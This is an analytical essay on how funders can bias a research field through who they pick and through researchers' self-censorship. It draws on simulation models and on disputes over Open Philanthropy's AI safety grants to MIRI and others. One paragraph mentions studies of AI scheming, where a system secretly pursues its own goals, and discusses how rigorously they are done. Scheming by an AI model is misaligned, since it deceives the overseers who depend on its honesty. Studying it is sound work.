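The company could still disrupt the consensus, and when methods were diverse enough it moved the community to the false conclusion. Diversity helped because the company only had to find scientists whose methods reject the true hypothesis more often than they confirm it. If scientists' chances of confirming the true hypothesis vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 31 of the 100 use such methods.

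Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also tried a funder that picked scientists at random. When it was the only source of money, the community usually reached the truth, though less reliably as methods became more diverse. When it worked alongside the company, the community took longer to agree on the truth and sometimes never did, but the company needed a more diverse community to do the same damage. They think lotteries for research money are worth exploring, and point out that most real schemes first filter proposals for quality. That filter could bring the problem back if all the reviewers share an outlook, because the lottery would draw only from proposals they had approved.

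In this model, scientists don't train students or leave the field. The bias comes entirely from who gets to run experiments, so it can arise even if scientists don't pass on their methods. But scientists without funding produce no evidence in the model, which gives funders more power than they usually have in medicine.

### From a drug company to a cause funder

Some of the models' assumptions also apply to AI safety research, even though its funders have no drug to sell and much of what they pay for is not a series of trials.

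Researchers who study AI risk disagree about methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less than their colleagues did, and they worked across disciplines less often. Many participants described tensions with mentors and institutions as a barrier to such studies. This only weakly supports the idea that students inherit their teachers' methods, because the survey did not follow students over time. But the findings do show that a funder can choose between researchers who favor different methods. Researchers also differ in their priors, which play much the same part in a risk estimate as a personal success rate does in the model.

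Holman and Bruner's most criticised assumption may fit a cause funder better than a drug company. A company can't know how a laboratory's next trial will turn out, but a foundation can often read an applicant's risk estimate in a blog post.

Inheritance could work faster in AI safety than in the simulation. In Holman and Bruner's community, a newcomer arrives only when someone leaves, but a foundation can make a field grow by paying for fellowships. Suppose a field has ten mentors, split evenly between two approaches, and trainees adopt their mentor's approach. A foundation pays for each mentor on one side to take four trainees, while each mentor on the other side can afford one. After one round of training, 71% of the field uses the favoured approach. If the trainees become mentors on the same terms, the share reaches 86% after the next round, without anyone changing their mind or losing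 a job.

"Productivity" then means papers, fellowships and former students, and the result about the second funder becomes a practical concern. A university or government agency that enters the field looking for people with strong records will find many whose work the first funder paid for. It could try to ignore that work, as in Holman and Bruner's second policy, and large, publicly disclosed grants may be easier to trace than a drug company's contracts. But if one funder had paid for most of the field, there would be little other work to judge researchers by.

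This result applies less well to research that consists of argument. In the model, a researcher who runs twice as many trials supplies twice as much evidence, and colleagues are right to give it more weight. But ten essays that argue from the same premises contain little more evidence than one, so after the first, the rest would hardly change a careful reader's beliefs. Money could change beliefs in this way only if readers respond to how many essays there are and how prominent they are. They may well do so, but neither model tests this.

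Experiments that produce countable results, such as those on scheming (when an AI system secretly pursues its own goals), are closer to the drug trials. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares scheming research with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. It says the studies of scheming often lack hypotheses and control conditions, though it also finds good practice in the field. A laboratory that counts every deceptive-looking reply will report more scheming than one that first checks how often the same replies appear when the system has nothing to gain. Both laboratories may be honest, but a funder who considers the higher count more important could end up supporting the less rigorous method.

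Medicine could settle its dispute over methods by counting deaths. Estimates of catastrophic risk can't be checked against outcomes in this way, although shorter-term forecasts, such as when AI systems will pass a given test, can be. Even ordinary checks may be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. The sample is small, only one person judged the papers, and Navaie's own margin of error allows a true rate as high as 28%. Still, a false consensus would probably last longer in this field than it did in cardiology.

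The largest difference between the company in Holman and Bruner's model and a cause funder is in what they want. The company prefers the worse action, so its influence is harmful by design, but a cause funder that happened to favour sound methods would spread them through the same process.

A funder who sincerely wants the truth can still run into this problem, because they have to guess who is likely to find it. Even a slight preference for people who agree with the funder can compound. Suppose a community of 20 starts evenly split between two methods, and newcomers copy their elders, as they do in Holman and Bruner's model. If one method is 10% more productive, it has a 71% chance of eventually taking over, compared with 50% if the two were equally productive. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) uses a related simulation to explore how apparent and actual success can diverge when scientists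 prefer to adopt theories that look successful. A funder who judges researchers by their past success runs a similar risk.

The fact that a company can exploit a diverse field doesn't mean a funder should prefer a uniform one. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) warns that communities whose funding makes their viewpoints more alike are more prone to confirmation bias and blind spots. If everyone in a field already shares the funder's assumptions, further selection changes little, but earlier selection may have made them alike.

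### What the simulations leave open

In Rubin and Šešelja's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the philosopher Hannah Rubin treats Holman and Bruner's model as a counterexample to the common belief that industry money can corrupt science only by corrupting scientists. One consistent case in which the scientists stay honest and the field still goes wrong is enough to refute that belief, provided the model's assumptions are plausible. Dunja Šešelja replies that an idealised model needs checking against data before anyone can rely on it for policy, though an unchecked one can still suggest hypotheses worth pursuing.

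The earlier model that Holman and Bruner built on shows why such checks matter. Zollman used it to show that a community can settle on a false theory when misleading results spread too quickly, and he suggested that this explained why doctors overlooked the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers for decades. *Social epistemology of science as theoretical social science*, by Koskinen, Kuorikoski and colleagues, reports that the effect turned out to depend on particular settings. Other researchers then found that more than 90% of the simulation runs matching the real timeline came from communities in which information travelled slowly, so Zollman's explanation was probably wrong, even though it had seemed to fit the history well. Holman and Bruner's result does not rest on that effect, and a model with a different design has since supported the same conclusion, but nobody has tested either funding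 model against the heart-drug case in a comparable way.

For AI safety the gap is wider, because nobody has measured the relevant quantities, which would be the extra output that a grant buys (F), how closely an applicant must match the funder's outlook (T), and how much researchers' methods differ (σ). The process also takes time. With a 2% chance of one departure per round, Holman and Bruner's community takes about 1,000 rounds to see as many departures as it has members, and no one knows how many years of real research that represents. Unlike real researchers, the scientists in both models cannot abandon a method after seeing it fail, as Winkle did, discount a colleague's results because the method looks weak, or invent a new method.

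The effect of selection can be tested. If selection is biasing a field, the field's average opinion should change mainly because different people enter and leave it. Suppose the average risk estimate among AI safety researchers rose from 10% to 20% over five years. If the researchers who were there throughout still averaged 10%, turnover would account for the whole rise. An investigator would then have to find out why the newcomers were more worried. Funders might have chosen them because they were worried, or better AI systems might have alarmed them before they applied.

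## Which researchers AI safety funders have chosen

The simulations do not show whether any AI safety funder has chosen people by their priors. The fullest public argument about this began on 20 December 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accused Open Philanthropy of letting bad beliefs about AI determine its funding. He invited people with inside knowledge of the organisation to show he was wrong.

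### Yudkowsky's charge

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) described what he believed Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists more widely (people who try to work out how to do the most good), had thought before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He believed they had expected human-level AI to take at least 30 years and had put the chance of "utter AI ruin" at 10% or lower. He also believed that these views had controlled who got funding, which would amount to grantee selection.

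Yudkowsky gave two reports by Open Philanthropy staff as examples. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train an AI system able to transform the world, partly by comparison with the human brain, and arrived at a median date of about 2050 for such a system. Joe Carlsmith broke the case for an AI catastrophe into a chain of steps, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to reach roughly 5%. Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the two reports were representative, and that views like these would determine MIRI's chances of a grant. He took this to mean that MIRI should address those premises if it wanted funding.

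If he remembers correctly, the conversation involved both selection and pressure, since Open Philanthropy might reject MIRI for its beliefs, or MIRI might rewrite its proposals to suit Open Philanthropy's beliefs. When a commenter asked how grantmakers' attitudes could spoil the work of earnest researchers, Yudkowsky said he expected a mixture of selection and researchers knowing "where their bread is buttered", but had no estimate of how much each contributed. As evidence that the two together were powerful, he said that a funder could hire supposed superforecasters and be told that AI had a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. That forecast was badly wrong, but forecasters can make such errors without a funder's influence.

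To change his mind, Yudkowsky wanted evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had controlled substantial sums before ChatGPT. He would not count internal debate or invitations to dissenters to give talks. This is a demanding but sensible test for a claim about selection, because an organisation can welcome arguments from people it would never fund.

### What the replies established

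Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, apparently wrote the most direct denial in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He said that many Open Philanthropy staff had put the risk above 10% and expected powerful AI in under 30 years, and that many also thought money could do more good if AI came early and was hard to control. His sense was that most of the AI safety funding had therefore gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's figures.

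A funder can reasonably prioritize scenarios in which powerful AI arrives soon, even if it thinks they are unlikely. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that powerful AI arrives within 15 years, and thinks a dollar spent now does five times as much good if that happens. The early scenario then contributes 1.0 to the expected benefit (0.2 × 5) and the later one 0.8 (0.8 × 1). Because more than half of the expected benefit comes from the early scenario, the funder's grants will look as if it expects powerful AI soon, even though its median estimate is more than 15 years away.

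Shlegeris cited Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director. Karnofsky estimated in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016) that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He wrote that without this estimate, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but he would not have given it such high priority.

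The statement supports Shlegeris on how Open Philanthropy set its priorities, but it doesn't contradict Yudkowsky on what the organisation thought most likely. Someone can give AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and still expect it after 2050. Yudkowsky had also already rejected this defence. He compared it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who concedes a 10% chance of serious flooding within the week while someone else is trying to get the passengers into lifeboats. He added that money given "just in case" tends to produce papers that do more harm than good. He was objecting there to what the grants paid for, and he could be right even if staff with high risk estimates approved every grant.

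In another reply, a researcher who had worked at CHAI, an academic AI safety centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarised the funder's outlook around 2020, if one had to attribute beliefs to an organisation. The researcher doubted that these beliefs had much effect on grants for technical research. Staff even withheld their views from grantees to avoid influencing them. Both people who replied knew Open Philanthropy well partly because it had supported their work, which also meant they were not disinterested.

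Other evidence also suggests that staff disagreed. In an earlier survey, four people at Open Philanthropy gave probabilities of 50%, 50%, 35% and 6% that AI systems pursuing unintended goals would drastically reduce the value of the future. Four answers are too few to represent an organisation, but they show that not all staff shared Carlsmith's estimate. Another commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously. They asked for secrecy because they feared that others would hear only that AI was important and rush to get involved. If the commenter is right, an applicant who relied on the published reports could have misjudged who was welcome.

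Yudkowsky had singled out effective altruists in Oxford, and several people defended them on the movement's forum. In 2017, the philosopher Toby Ord had asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for human-level AI without seeing one another's. The eight median dates he reported were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079, so six of the eight expected it within 18 years. This is good evidence against the claim about Oxford, since Ord collected the dates at the time. It is weak evidence about Open Philanthropy's money, which other people controlled.

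Several replies defended the two reports. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another effective altruist, saw them as earnest attempts to reason in public, and conceded only that it was "kinda" confounding that their authors worked at a big funder. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra was forecasting a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, and he still thought a median of about 2050 was reasonable for that. Yudkowsky accepted that Open Philanthropy's staff were earnest, but thought they had let "what plays well with our funders and friends" influence their timelines. If he was right, the grantmakers were themselves subject to pressure.

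The exchange partly supports Yudkowsky's claim about beliefs, since a well-placed critic accepted his figures as a rough summary. It offers much less support for his claim that those beliefs controlled the funding. His opponents did not meet his test either, because none of them listed specific grants alongside the risk estimates of the people who approved them.

### What MIRI was paid, and why

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for some of its grants to MIRI. In 2016 it considered giving the institute about $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 instead.

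Most of MIRI's research at the time belonged to an agenda called Agent Foundations, a mathematical study of how a highly reliable reasoner would work. One problem it studies is how to assign sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to check. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed them, except for one still-confidential result that only insiders saw. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

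In explaining its grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy counted it in MIRI's favour that the group seemed to assign "an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents". The staff thought the field would benefit from some people who concentrated on how standard approaches could fail. They also saw it as a strength that MIRI's values were close to their own.

The more seriously the funder took short timelines, the worse MIRI's research looked, which is not what Yudkowsky's account would suggest. The advisers agreed strongly that Agent Foundations was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's systems. A grantmaker who was sure that transformative AI was 50 years away would have had one less reason to refuse the larger sum.

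The main reason Open Philanthropy's staff gave for refusing MIRI the larger grant was their doubt about its research. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that Open Philanthropy had chosen the lower figure to avoid associating itself with MIRI, and the staff's account partly supports this. They felt they could justify anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and settled on the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". They also complained that MIRI communicated in undiplomatic ways that put mainstream researchers off the subject. That complaint is about manner, but it may not be independent of MIRI's beliefs, since people who expect everyone to die are likely to say so in ways others find undiplomatic.

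The choice of reviewers may have affected Open Philanthropy's judgment of MIRI. Its advisers on MIRI's work were Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Karnofsky had based his view of AI timelines largely on long discussions with the last three, whom he described as close friends and not a representative sample of researchers. Those three were doing machine learning research, and one of Open Philanthropy's reservations was that MIRI had very little experience of it. A panel of logicians might have been more sympathetic. The staff were open about much of this, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

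| Date | Money for MIRI | How the donor decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Staff judgement after reviews of five results |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | Staff judgement after one very positive outside review |
| February 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | Committee |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Committee |
| Early 2026 | $10 million | Personal gift from Dustin Moskovitz, no reason published |

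The sums grew quickly. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), an outstanding machine learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical claims. The advisers were still sceptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy's staff now thought MIRI's research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. They were also less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement, because they had made more grants in the field. They aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

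A committee of staff and outside advisers then set the amounts, starting with the grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). As Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains, each member proposed how to divide a budget among several grantees, and the funder averaged the proposals. Averaging gives an enthusiastic minority some influence. If four members want to give a group $1 million and a fifth wants to give it $11 million, the group receives $3 million, compared with $1 million under a majority vote. But all the members came from what Open Philanthropy called "a small set of close-in people", so averaging gave weight only to minority views within that set. The committee also set the amount for 2020, when Open Philanthropy described the pros and cons of supporting MIRI as much the same as before.

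The four general grants total about $14.6 million, and the largest dates from the same year as Cotra's report. A funder that rejected everyone who disagreed with it about ruin would not have given MIRI that money. Open Philanthropy may still have applied a milder filter, since MIRI might have received more if its staff had shared the funder's outlook. The grants also cannot disprove what Yudkowsky remembers. Carlsmith's report appeared in 2021, so a conversation about both reports probably took place after the last of these grants was decided.

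Moskovitz's gift came within weeks of Yudkowsky's post. By then, MIRI had turned from technical research to warning the public about the race to build superintelligence (MIRI, 2025). Its end-of-2025 fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from individuals and $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, well short of the $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Moskovitz. His reasons are not public, and MIRI thanked him personally, not Coefficient Giving. Still, Moskovitz provides most of Coefficient's money, and his gift to MIRI, one of the most alarmed groups in the field, was larger than any single grant Open Philanthropy had made to it.

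### Alarm, calm or the middle

Critics outside the field often make the opposite charge, that donors who fear AI pay people who share their fear. This is partly true of any funder devoted to a cause. Karnofsky gave AI high priority because he thought it might soon be transformative, and Open Philanthropy valued MIRI partly because it would bring more technical people to the subject. A researcher who thought the danger was imaginary would have had little to offer such a programme and probably wouldn't have wanted to join it.

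However, the funder did not simply reward alarm. In Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky warned that raising the profile of the risks had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage and could lead to premature regulation. The funder also marked MIRI down for being undiplomatic.

Both charges can be true if a funder prefers people near its own, intermediate view. The ten invented researchers had private risk estimates of 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70 percent. Suppose a funder now backs the six between 5% and 30%, whose average is about 13%. The two researchers at 1% and 2% would see the grantees as alarmists, while the two at 50% and 70% would see them as complacent.

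The effect is also easy to miss, because the median estimate is 10% both among the six grantees and among all ten researchers. The standard deviation, however, is 22 points among all ten and 9 among the grantees. To find out whether a funder prefers middling estimates, researchers would therefore need to check whether extreme estimates are missing, and to consider who would otherwise have done the research. AI safety grantees may seem to have been chosen for their worry when compared with AI researchers in general, but for their calm when compared with MIRI.

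There is little evidence that funders prefer researchers with moderate risk estimates. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI but gave it less than it could have used. A funder with that preference might do this, but so might one that simply found the research weak. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a record of rejected applicants, with their risk estimates and some independent measure of their ability.

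### The hundreds who disagree

Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy worked on AI governance and policy, answered complaints about selection more than a year before Yudkowsky's post. He said in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that the organisation had funded hundreds of people who had major disagreements with it about fundamental premises, including some who doubted that AI poses catastrophic risks at all. He said grantees often disagreed with one another and sometimes lobbied for nearly opposite policies. He also warned that most guesses about why Open Philanthropy had turned someone down were wrong.

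If the count is right, it rules out a strict test of belief. But it doesn't include how much money each person received, and what a field can study depends on that. Suppose 300 dissenters each received $10,000, perhaps as a stipend or travel grant. Their total would be $3 million, about 8% of Redwood's $36 million grant from Coefficient. At $120,000 each, their total would match Redwood's grant. Muehlhauser did not give amounts, so his statement is consistent with either case.

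Counting people may overstate the share of money that went to those with unusual opinions. Muehlhauser wrote that most of the funding on AI risk had gone to developing talent and to basic research. Talent programmes support many people for short periods, often early in their careers, while a research institute may spend millions on a few dozen staff. An accurate count could therefore include many fellows with unusual opinions and very few heads of laboratories.

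MIRI's $14.6 million belongs in the dissenters' total because MIRI rejected some of Open Philanthropy's basic assumptions, but MIRI was more worried about AI than the funder was. Judging whether Open Philanthropy pays for doubts about the danger would require a separate figure for grantees who think the danger is small. Muehlhauser gave only one example of a grantee who doubted it altogether. Open Philanthropy also paid for arguments against its assumptions through an essay prize, the AI Worldviews Contest.

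A funder's own lists also need checking. In the same thread, Muehlhauser posted a colleague's examples of staff and grantees who had criticised leading AI companies. A reader questioned some of the names, and Muehlhauser confirmed that two were journalists at a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. The mistake was small and he corrected it openly, but outsiders cannot check the figure of "hundreds" in the same way without the names.

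Muehlhauser's own opinions also bear on Yudkowsky's test. In a separate post, Muehlhauser wrote that since 2010 his "inside view", the conclusion he reached before deferring to others, had been that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. After allowing for other people's views, he was more agnostic and had not consistently thought this outcome probable. So at least one person who influenced grants did not have the kind of low risk estimate Yudkowsky described, though it is less clear which of his two views guided his recommendations.

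The donor can also narrow the field after the staff have formed opinions. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre policy advocacy on AI. His team recommended such work to other donors, and he said the shortage was of promising projects, not money. A critic in the thread replied that the team did not know most of the people who could do this work, partly because of its own earlier choices. Both may be right. If conservatives have heard for years that a funder is not interested in them, few will start organisations that need its support, and its staff will find few conservative organisations to recommend.

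### Selection before anyone decides

Much of this selection happens before a grantmaker reads a proposal. Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers able to do good work on AI safety, of whom 100 consider the risk serious. Half of the worried group apply for a grant, but only 2% of the other 900 do, because the rest aren't interested in the subject. The funder receives 50 applications from worried researchers and 18 from the others. Hiding applicants' opinions from the judges would not correct this imbalance. Even if the funder picked winners by lottery, about 74% of its grantees would be worried, compared with 10% of the researchers who could have applied.

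The people most alarmed about AI risk may also stay away from funders. Yudkowsky said he had not engaged much with Open Philanthropy because he thought it a lost cause. Like the forensic psychologists who refused to work for one side, he partly ruled himself out. A funder willing to support such people could therefore still receive few proposals from them.

Open Philanthropy also helped create its pool of applicants. One grant of $150,000 paid for a retraining programme at MIRI that would offer stipends to programmers and other technical people considering a move into work on AI risk. MIRI believed the money would make it easier for "aligned individuals" to leave their jobs, and expected the transition to take three to six months. Open Philanthropy also recommended $7.5 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, as part of its effort to enlarge the community of people who study humanity's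 long-run future.

Such grants make sense when a field has few workers. But even a fair grant round can later favour the funder's outlook, because the funder has already paid to recruit many of the applicants. The effect would be stronger if recruits later became grantmakers, and there is some evidence about where grantmakers come from.

In 2025 an advocate for AI legislation published a census of the staff who handle AI safety grants at five funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. The census, based on LinkedIn profiles and the funders' staff biographies, found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. One person had spent a decade as chief development officer at a mainstream charity, which mostly involves raising money. Three others had a few years' experience as team leaders or front-line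 staff at mainstream nonprofits, and two had held brief, unrelated posts. A typical grantmaker had done some AI safety research, then worked for a small effective altruist organisation, and then joined a funder from the same movement.

The advocate sent the findings to all five funders before publication and received several corrections, none of which changed the main result. But online profiles leave things out, and the advocate, who had run a lobbying group, was arguing that funders neglected advocacy in favour of research. More importantly, two people with the same career path through effective altruism can have risk estimates of 5% and 50%, as the four answers from Open Philanthropy's staff suggest. The census is evidence that grantmakers share training and acquaintances, which could lead them to trust the same sort of evidence and know the same applicants, but it can't show that they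 rejected anyone for having the wrong prior.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the field's culture through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged into a single community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, someone may learn about the risk on a forum, take career advice from people who consider it urgent, and later do research that others on the forum cite. Their analysis can explain how a shared outlook might persist without orders from a funder, but not how much of that outlook depends on money, because it doesn't compare the community with similar researchers who left it or never received support.

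### Why competence is hard to separate from agreement

Funders say they look for competent people who care about the problem. Concern is easier to link to beliefs about risk than competence is. Funders that want dedicated staff will usually get people who are worried, since most people who give up a career to prevent a catastrophe do so because they think it fairly likely.

A grantmaker's own views can affect even judgments of competence, which seems a more neutral criterion. Yudkowsky said that Carlsmith's report committed the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a modest probability, and multiplies them into a reassuringly small number. Six stages at 60% each give about 5%, but if the right figure for each stage, given that the earlier ones have happened, is 80%, the result is 26%. A grantmaker who considers the method careful will think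 better of researchers who use it than one who considers it a fallacy. Both could sincerely report having judged only the quality of the reasoning, yet the first would tend to choose people with low risk estimates and the second people with high ones.

An applicant's agreement with a funder can affect the funder's assessment of them even when the funder reasons correctly. Suppose a grantmaker is 80% sure of some claim about AI, and that good researchers get questions like this right 75% of the time and poor ones 50% of the time. Before reading anything, the grantmaker thinks an applicant is equally likely to be good or poor. A good researcher then has a 65% chance of agreeing with the grantmaker (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25), and a poor one has a 50% chance. By Bayes' rule, an applicant who agrees has a 57% chance of being good, and one who disagrees has a 41% chance.

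Agreement or disagreement on one question changes the chance only modestly, but an application may reveal opinions on several. If the applicant agrees with the grantmaker on three independent questions of this kind, the chance rises to 69%, and if they disagree on all three, it falls to 26%. The grantmaker reaches these estimates without wanting to reward agreement, and may even admire dissent. The calculation is the same whether or not the claims are true, so if they are false, it leads the grantmaker to pass over the people most likely to point that out.

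In other fields, a record of results would soon outweigh these impressions, but AI safety grantmakers have less to go on. Navaie's review of ten alignment papers found no independent checks of their main claims, and only one paper met the review's standard for transparency. Open Philanthropy had the same trouble judging MIRI. Before the 2016 reviews, MIRI's staff predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion, whether or not the research had made progress. The prediction came true, but that did not show whether MIRI's work was weak or merely hard to appreciate from outside.

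The review that helped change Open Philanthropy's mind in 2017 raises the same problem. The funder trusted the reviewer because one of its close advisers and the wider machine learning community both considered the person outstanding, and because the person was interested in AI safety. It had previously found nobody with all these qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research as this reviewer was. The wider community's respect was a check independent of the funder's circle. But machine learning researchers who thought the whole subject of AI safety misguided could not have met the requirement of being interested in it.

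## Anticipating the next grant

An honest grantmaker may think slightly less of applicants who disagree with them, because disagreement can look like poor judgement. Applicants can anticipate this, and some may decide to disagree less.

### What disagreement seems to cost

A researcher may form a belief about what the funder thinks from a published report, a remark at a conference or a list of recent grants. If they also believe that disagreeing would make renewal less likely, they may drop a topic, shift an estimate toward the funder's view, soften their tone or say nothing. They may do this even if both beliefs are false.

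A simple formula gives the size of the temptation. Suppose a researcher thinks a grant has a chance p of renewal if they keep quiet and a lower chance q if they speak. The grant is worth V to them, and their next best option is worth A. On average, keeping quiet is worth pV + (1 − p)A and speaking is worth qV + (1 − q)A. The difference is the price of speaking:

Expected cost = (p − q) × (V − A)

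If the researcher thinks speaking would lower the chance of renewal from 0.8 to 0.7, and the grant is worth 100 units more than the next best option, the expected loss from speaking is 10 units. If the grant were worth only 10 units more, the expected loss would be 1 unit.

The formula depends on what the researcher believes the funder will do, not on what the funder intends. A foundation that would never punish a critic still imposes a cost of 10 on a researcher who believes it might. This holds even if the researcher thinks punishment is unlikely, because a one-in-eight chance that the criticism would rule out renewal is enough to lower the estimated probability of renewal from 0.8 to 0.7.

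Whether a loss of 10 units keeps someone quiet depends on what they would gain by speaking. Most of the benefit of a good criticism goes to other people. If publishing it is worth 6 units to the researcher and 50 to the rest of the field, the researcher will stay quiet unless they are willing to make a sacrifice for the field. A software engineer who had moved into this community argued that critics should make that sacrifice, because nobody can respond to a funder's intolerance if it stays hidden. The engineer admitted that someone with that background would at worst have to return to a job in industry, and that others would find the sacrifice harder.

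The expected loss is also larger for someone responsible for other people's jobs. Suppose the director of an institute relies on a grant that pays for 20 people and is worth 2,000 units more than the alternative. If the chance of renewal falls by one percentage point, the director's expected loss is 20 units, twice what the lone researcher loses from a ten-point fall. A director may therefore want to stop a paper that its author would gladly risk publishing, even if the director thinks the danger is much smaller than the author does.

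### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

Something like this may have happened with "Democratising Risk", a paper by Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They criticised the study of existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, including AI) for lacking a rigorous and safe method. Their main target was an outlook they called the techno-utopian approach, which they thought dominated the field.

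When the paper came out in December 2021, Cremer described how hard it had been to publish. It had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom she and Kemp had sought out as likely sceptics. The two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over whether to publish, whether the authors they criticised would be upset, and whether funders would turn against the pair and their institutions.

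Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or did not dominate, and that the community already welcomed criticism. According to Cremer, the same people then tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending important funders. Senior scholars said privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Other people thanked the two for "standing in the firing line", and some who agreed with them asked them to keep that agreement private. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears about funding were warranted.

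A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy, replied that they were not. The Future of Humanity Institute had dozens of researchers and steady Open Philanthropy grants, so it seemed inconceivable that a single paper would end them. Kemp's centre did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no grant to lose. Open Philanthropy also supported dozens of AI organisations, and some of their staff had surely contradicted it already. The former employee had spent a lot of time looking for a documented case of retaliation and had not found one.

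These arguments make retaliation against the Future of Humanity Institute look unlikely. The point about Kemp's centre is weaker, because a centre without a grant can still hope for one. The lack of a documented case is also hard to interpret. Funders often don't explain refusals, so a critic might never learn that a refusal was punishment, or might wrongly blame an ordinary refusal on their criticism.

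Cremer agreed with much of the reply. She and Kemp had asked the senior scholars for evidence that Open Philanthropy would punish criticism and found their arguments unconvincing, and her own experience of its staff suggested the opposite. But she thought it a mistake to discuss only what Open Philanthropy would do, because people with influence over junior researchers' funding and posts had acted on the belief that it would punish critics. Researchers lower in the hierarchy could do harm this way, she wrote, even if the foundation behaved perfectly well.

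The new recruit was arguing about how much criticising Open Philanthropy actually reduced a person's chance of funding, and Cremer about how much people thought it did. They may both be right. If so, Open Philanthropy could not have solved the problem just by treating critics fairly, because critics would also have had to see it fund people who had criticised it.

Cremer and Kemp heard the comments first-hand, but they kept the senior scholars anonymous, so nobody else can ask those scholars what they meant. A reviewer who disliked the paper might have found it easier to mention funders than to call the argument weak, although nobody has shown that this happened. Cremer also reported that the best predictor of a negative reaction was how closely a reviewer identified with effective altruism, so loyalty may have mattered as much as money. The paper did appear, and one prominent effective altruist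 responded by saying sorry for what the two had been through and inviting people who wanted funding for serious criticism of the movement's ideas to get in touch.

### Testimony from funders and critics

According to Open Philanthropy's *Managing funder grantee dynamics responsibly*, potential grantees often fear that critical feedback could jeopardise their funding, and by default the foundation's staff do not hear much of it. If staff tell a grantee that some activity would be good, the grantee will occasionally submit a major proposal to do it, even if the grantee knows more about it and thinks it is a bad idea. Casual interest from staff can lead people to put a lot of work into plans they hope the foundation will fund. This account is especially useful because a funder has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

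This evidence relates more directly to the content of research than the "Democratising Risk" dispute does, because it concerns what grantees choose to work on. But the account covers all of Open Philanthropy's causes and gives no frequency more precise than "occasionally".

The foundation has tried several remedies. It encourages programme officers to say when an idea is off the cuff and that they would defer to the grantee's judgement. Officers must get approval before expressing strong interest in a project. To draw out criticism, they may ask what a grantee would complain about by the water cooler, and they try to change something tangible in response so that critics feel rewarded. Open Philanthropy also surveys its grantees anonymously. Someone who had worked for another funder doubted that such surveys can solve the problem, because a grantee often can't describe a specific complaint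 without revealing which grant it concerns.

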